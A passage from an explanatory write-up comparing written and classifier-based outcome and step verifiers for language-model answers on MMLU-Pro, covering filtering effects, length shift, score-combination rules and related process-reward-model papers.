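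This filter kept 51.1% of the training solutions for the written outcome verifier and 28.0% for the written step verifier. The step verifier also had fewer checks to learn from (94,156 compared with 171,780). The table shows some of the subjects. The length shift is the Wasserstein distance, or how far the lengths of the training solutions would have to move to match those in the test.

| Subject | Solutions kept, outcome (%) | Solutions kept, step (%) | Length shift, outcome | Length shift, step |
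|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 37.0 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| Chemistry | 71.9 | 30.1 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Physics | 77.0 | 34.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Mathematics | 70.3 | 30.8 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Law | 51.6 | 22.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| History | 28.4 | 26.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The written step verifier was therefore trained on shorter solutions than those it was tested on. It gained less over majority voting in subjects where this difference in length was larger (a correlation of −0.63), while the other three verifiers showed no such pattern. In the PRM800K experiment, filtering instead brought training lengths closer to test lengths, which might help explain why the same recipe worked there.

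When the team relaxed the filter so that a check no longer had to match every step label, the share of solutions it kept rose to 45.5% and the overall length shift fell from 3.1 to 2.0, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. If the filter were the main problem, removing a third of the shift should have helped more, so some of the weakness must have another cause. Stopping at the first error is a plausible one, since relaxing the filter doesn't change that.

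### What the comparison covers

MMLU-Pro questions are multiple choice, with up to ten options. This suits outcome verifiers, because every training solution can be labeled exactly without human annotation. The test also counts only right answers, so the results don't show which verifier would better help a lawyer or a doctor find where an argument fails.

Lee and colleagues trained the verifiers by imitation, using LoRA, a method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of weights added to each base model. They expect full training to give the same pattern. They didn't let the verifiers use tools, although searching for documents or running code can correct some mistakes in automatic labels. They used the verifiers only to select answers, not as training rewards.

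The comparison also tested each verifier on its own. On AgentProcessBench, step labels helped mainly when added to an outcome prediction, and combining the two might also beat the written outcome verifier here.

The paper's advice is more qualified than its headline result. It recommends a step classifier when solutions are short, the labels are clean and the verifier has to be fast. For long solutions or a mixture of subjects, it recommends the written outcome verifier, or the outcome classifier if there isn't enough compute for written checks.

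### Attempts to repair step scores

Combining the step classifier's scores differently did not improve its results in Lee's tables, as it should have if the trouble came from letting one low score decide the score of a whole solution. Averaged over the five policies, the lowest score gave 65.4%, the product 65.2%, the last step 64.5% and the average 64.1%. The last two rules did worst, although they penalize a corrected mistake least. In Mia's corrected sum, for example, the lowest score is 0.10, but the average is 0.79 and the score of the last step is 0.97. The result is less surprising given the labels, because a classifier trained without examples of successful corrections has no basis for giving the last step of a corrected solution a high score.

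Changing the labels looks more promising, but several later projects keep the rule that causes the problem. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (May 2026) defines the task as finding the first wrong step, on the grounds that it is unclear what "correct" means for later steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) learns step scores from outcome labels, which could avoid the judge model's mistakes, but it treats any partial solution with an error as wrong, however the solution continues.

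*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* looks for corrections but uses them as evidence against the earlier step. In Mia's original problem, this method would count the one lucky continuation from the false total as a failure, lowering the false step's label from 1/8 to 0. The label would then better reflect whether the step is valid, but it wouldn't train a PRM to give the finished solution a high score.

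*ContextPRM* (2025), which came out a month before Lee's paper, trains a PRM to score each step on whether it fits coherently with its context instead of whether it is correct in isolation. It reports consistent gains outside mathematics, where earlier PRMs had struggled. Such a PRM might score a correction like "wait, 12 + 10 is 22" more fairly, because the correction is a coherent next step. It might also give a high score to the argument about the advertised coat, where the conclusion follows from a false statement of the law.

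None of this is good evidence that step scores once again outperform outcome scores, because beating an earlier PRM is easier than beating a written outcome verifier trained on the same solutions. A fairer test could start with AgentProcessBench's labelling rule, which stops penalising an agent once it has explicitly corrected its mistake. A developer could label the 14-subject solutions by this rule, train a written step verifier that reads each solution to the end, and compare it with the written outcome verifier on the same questions.
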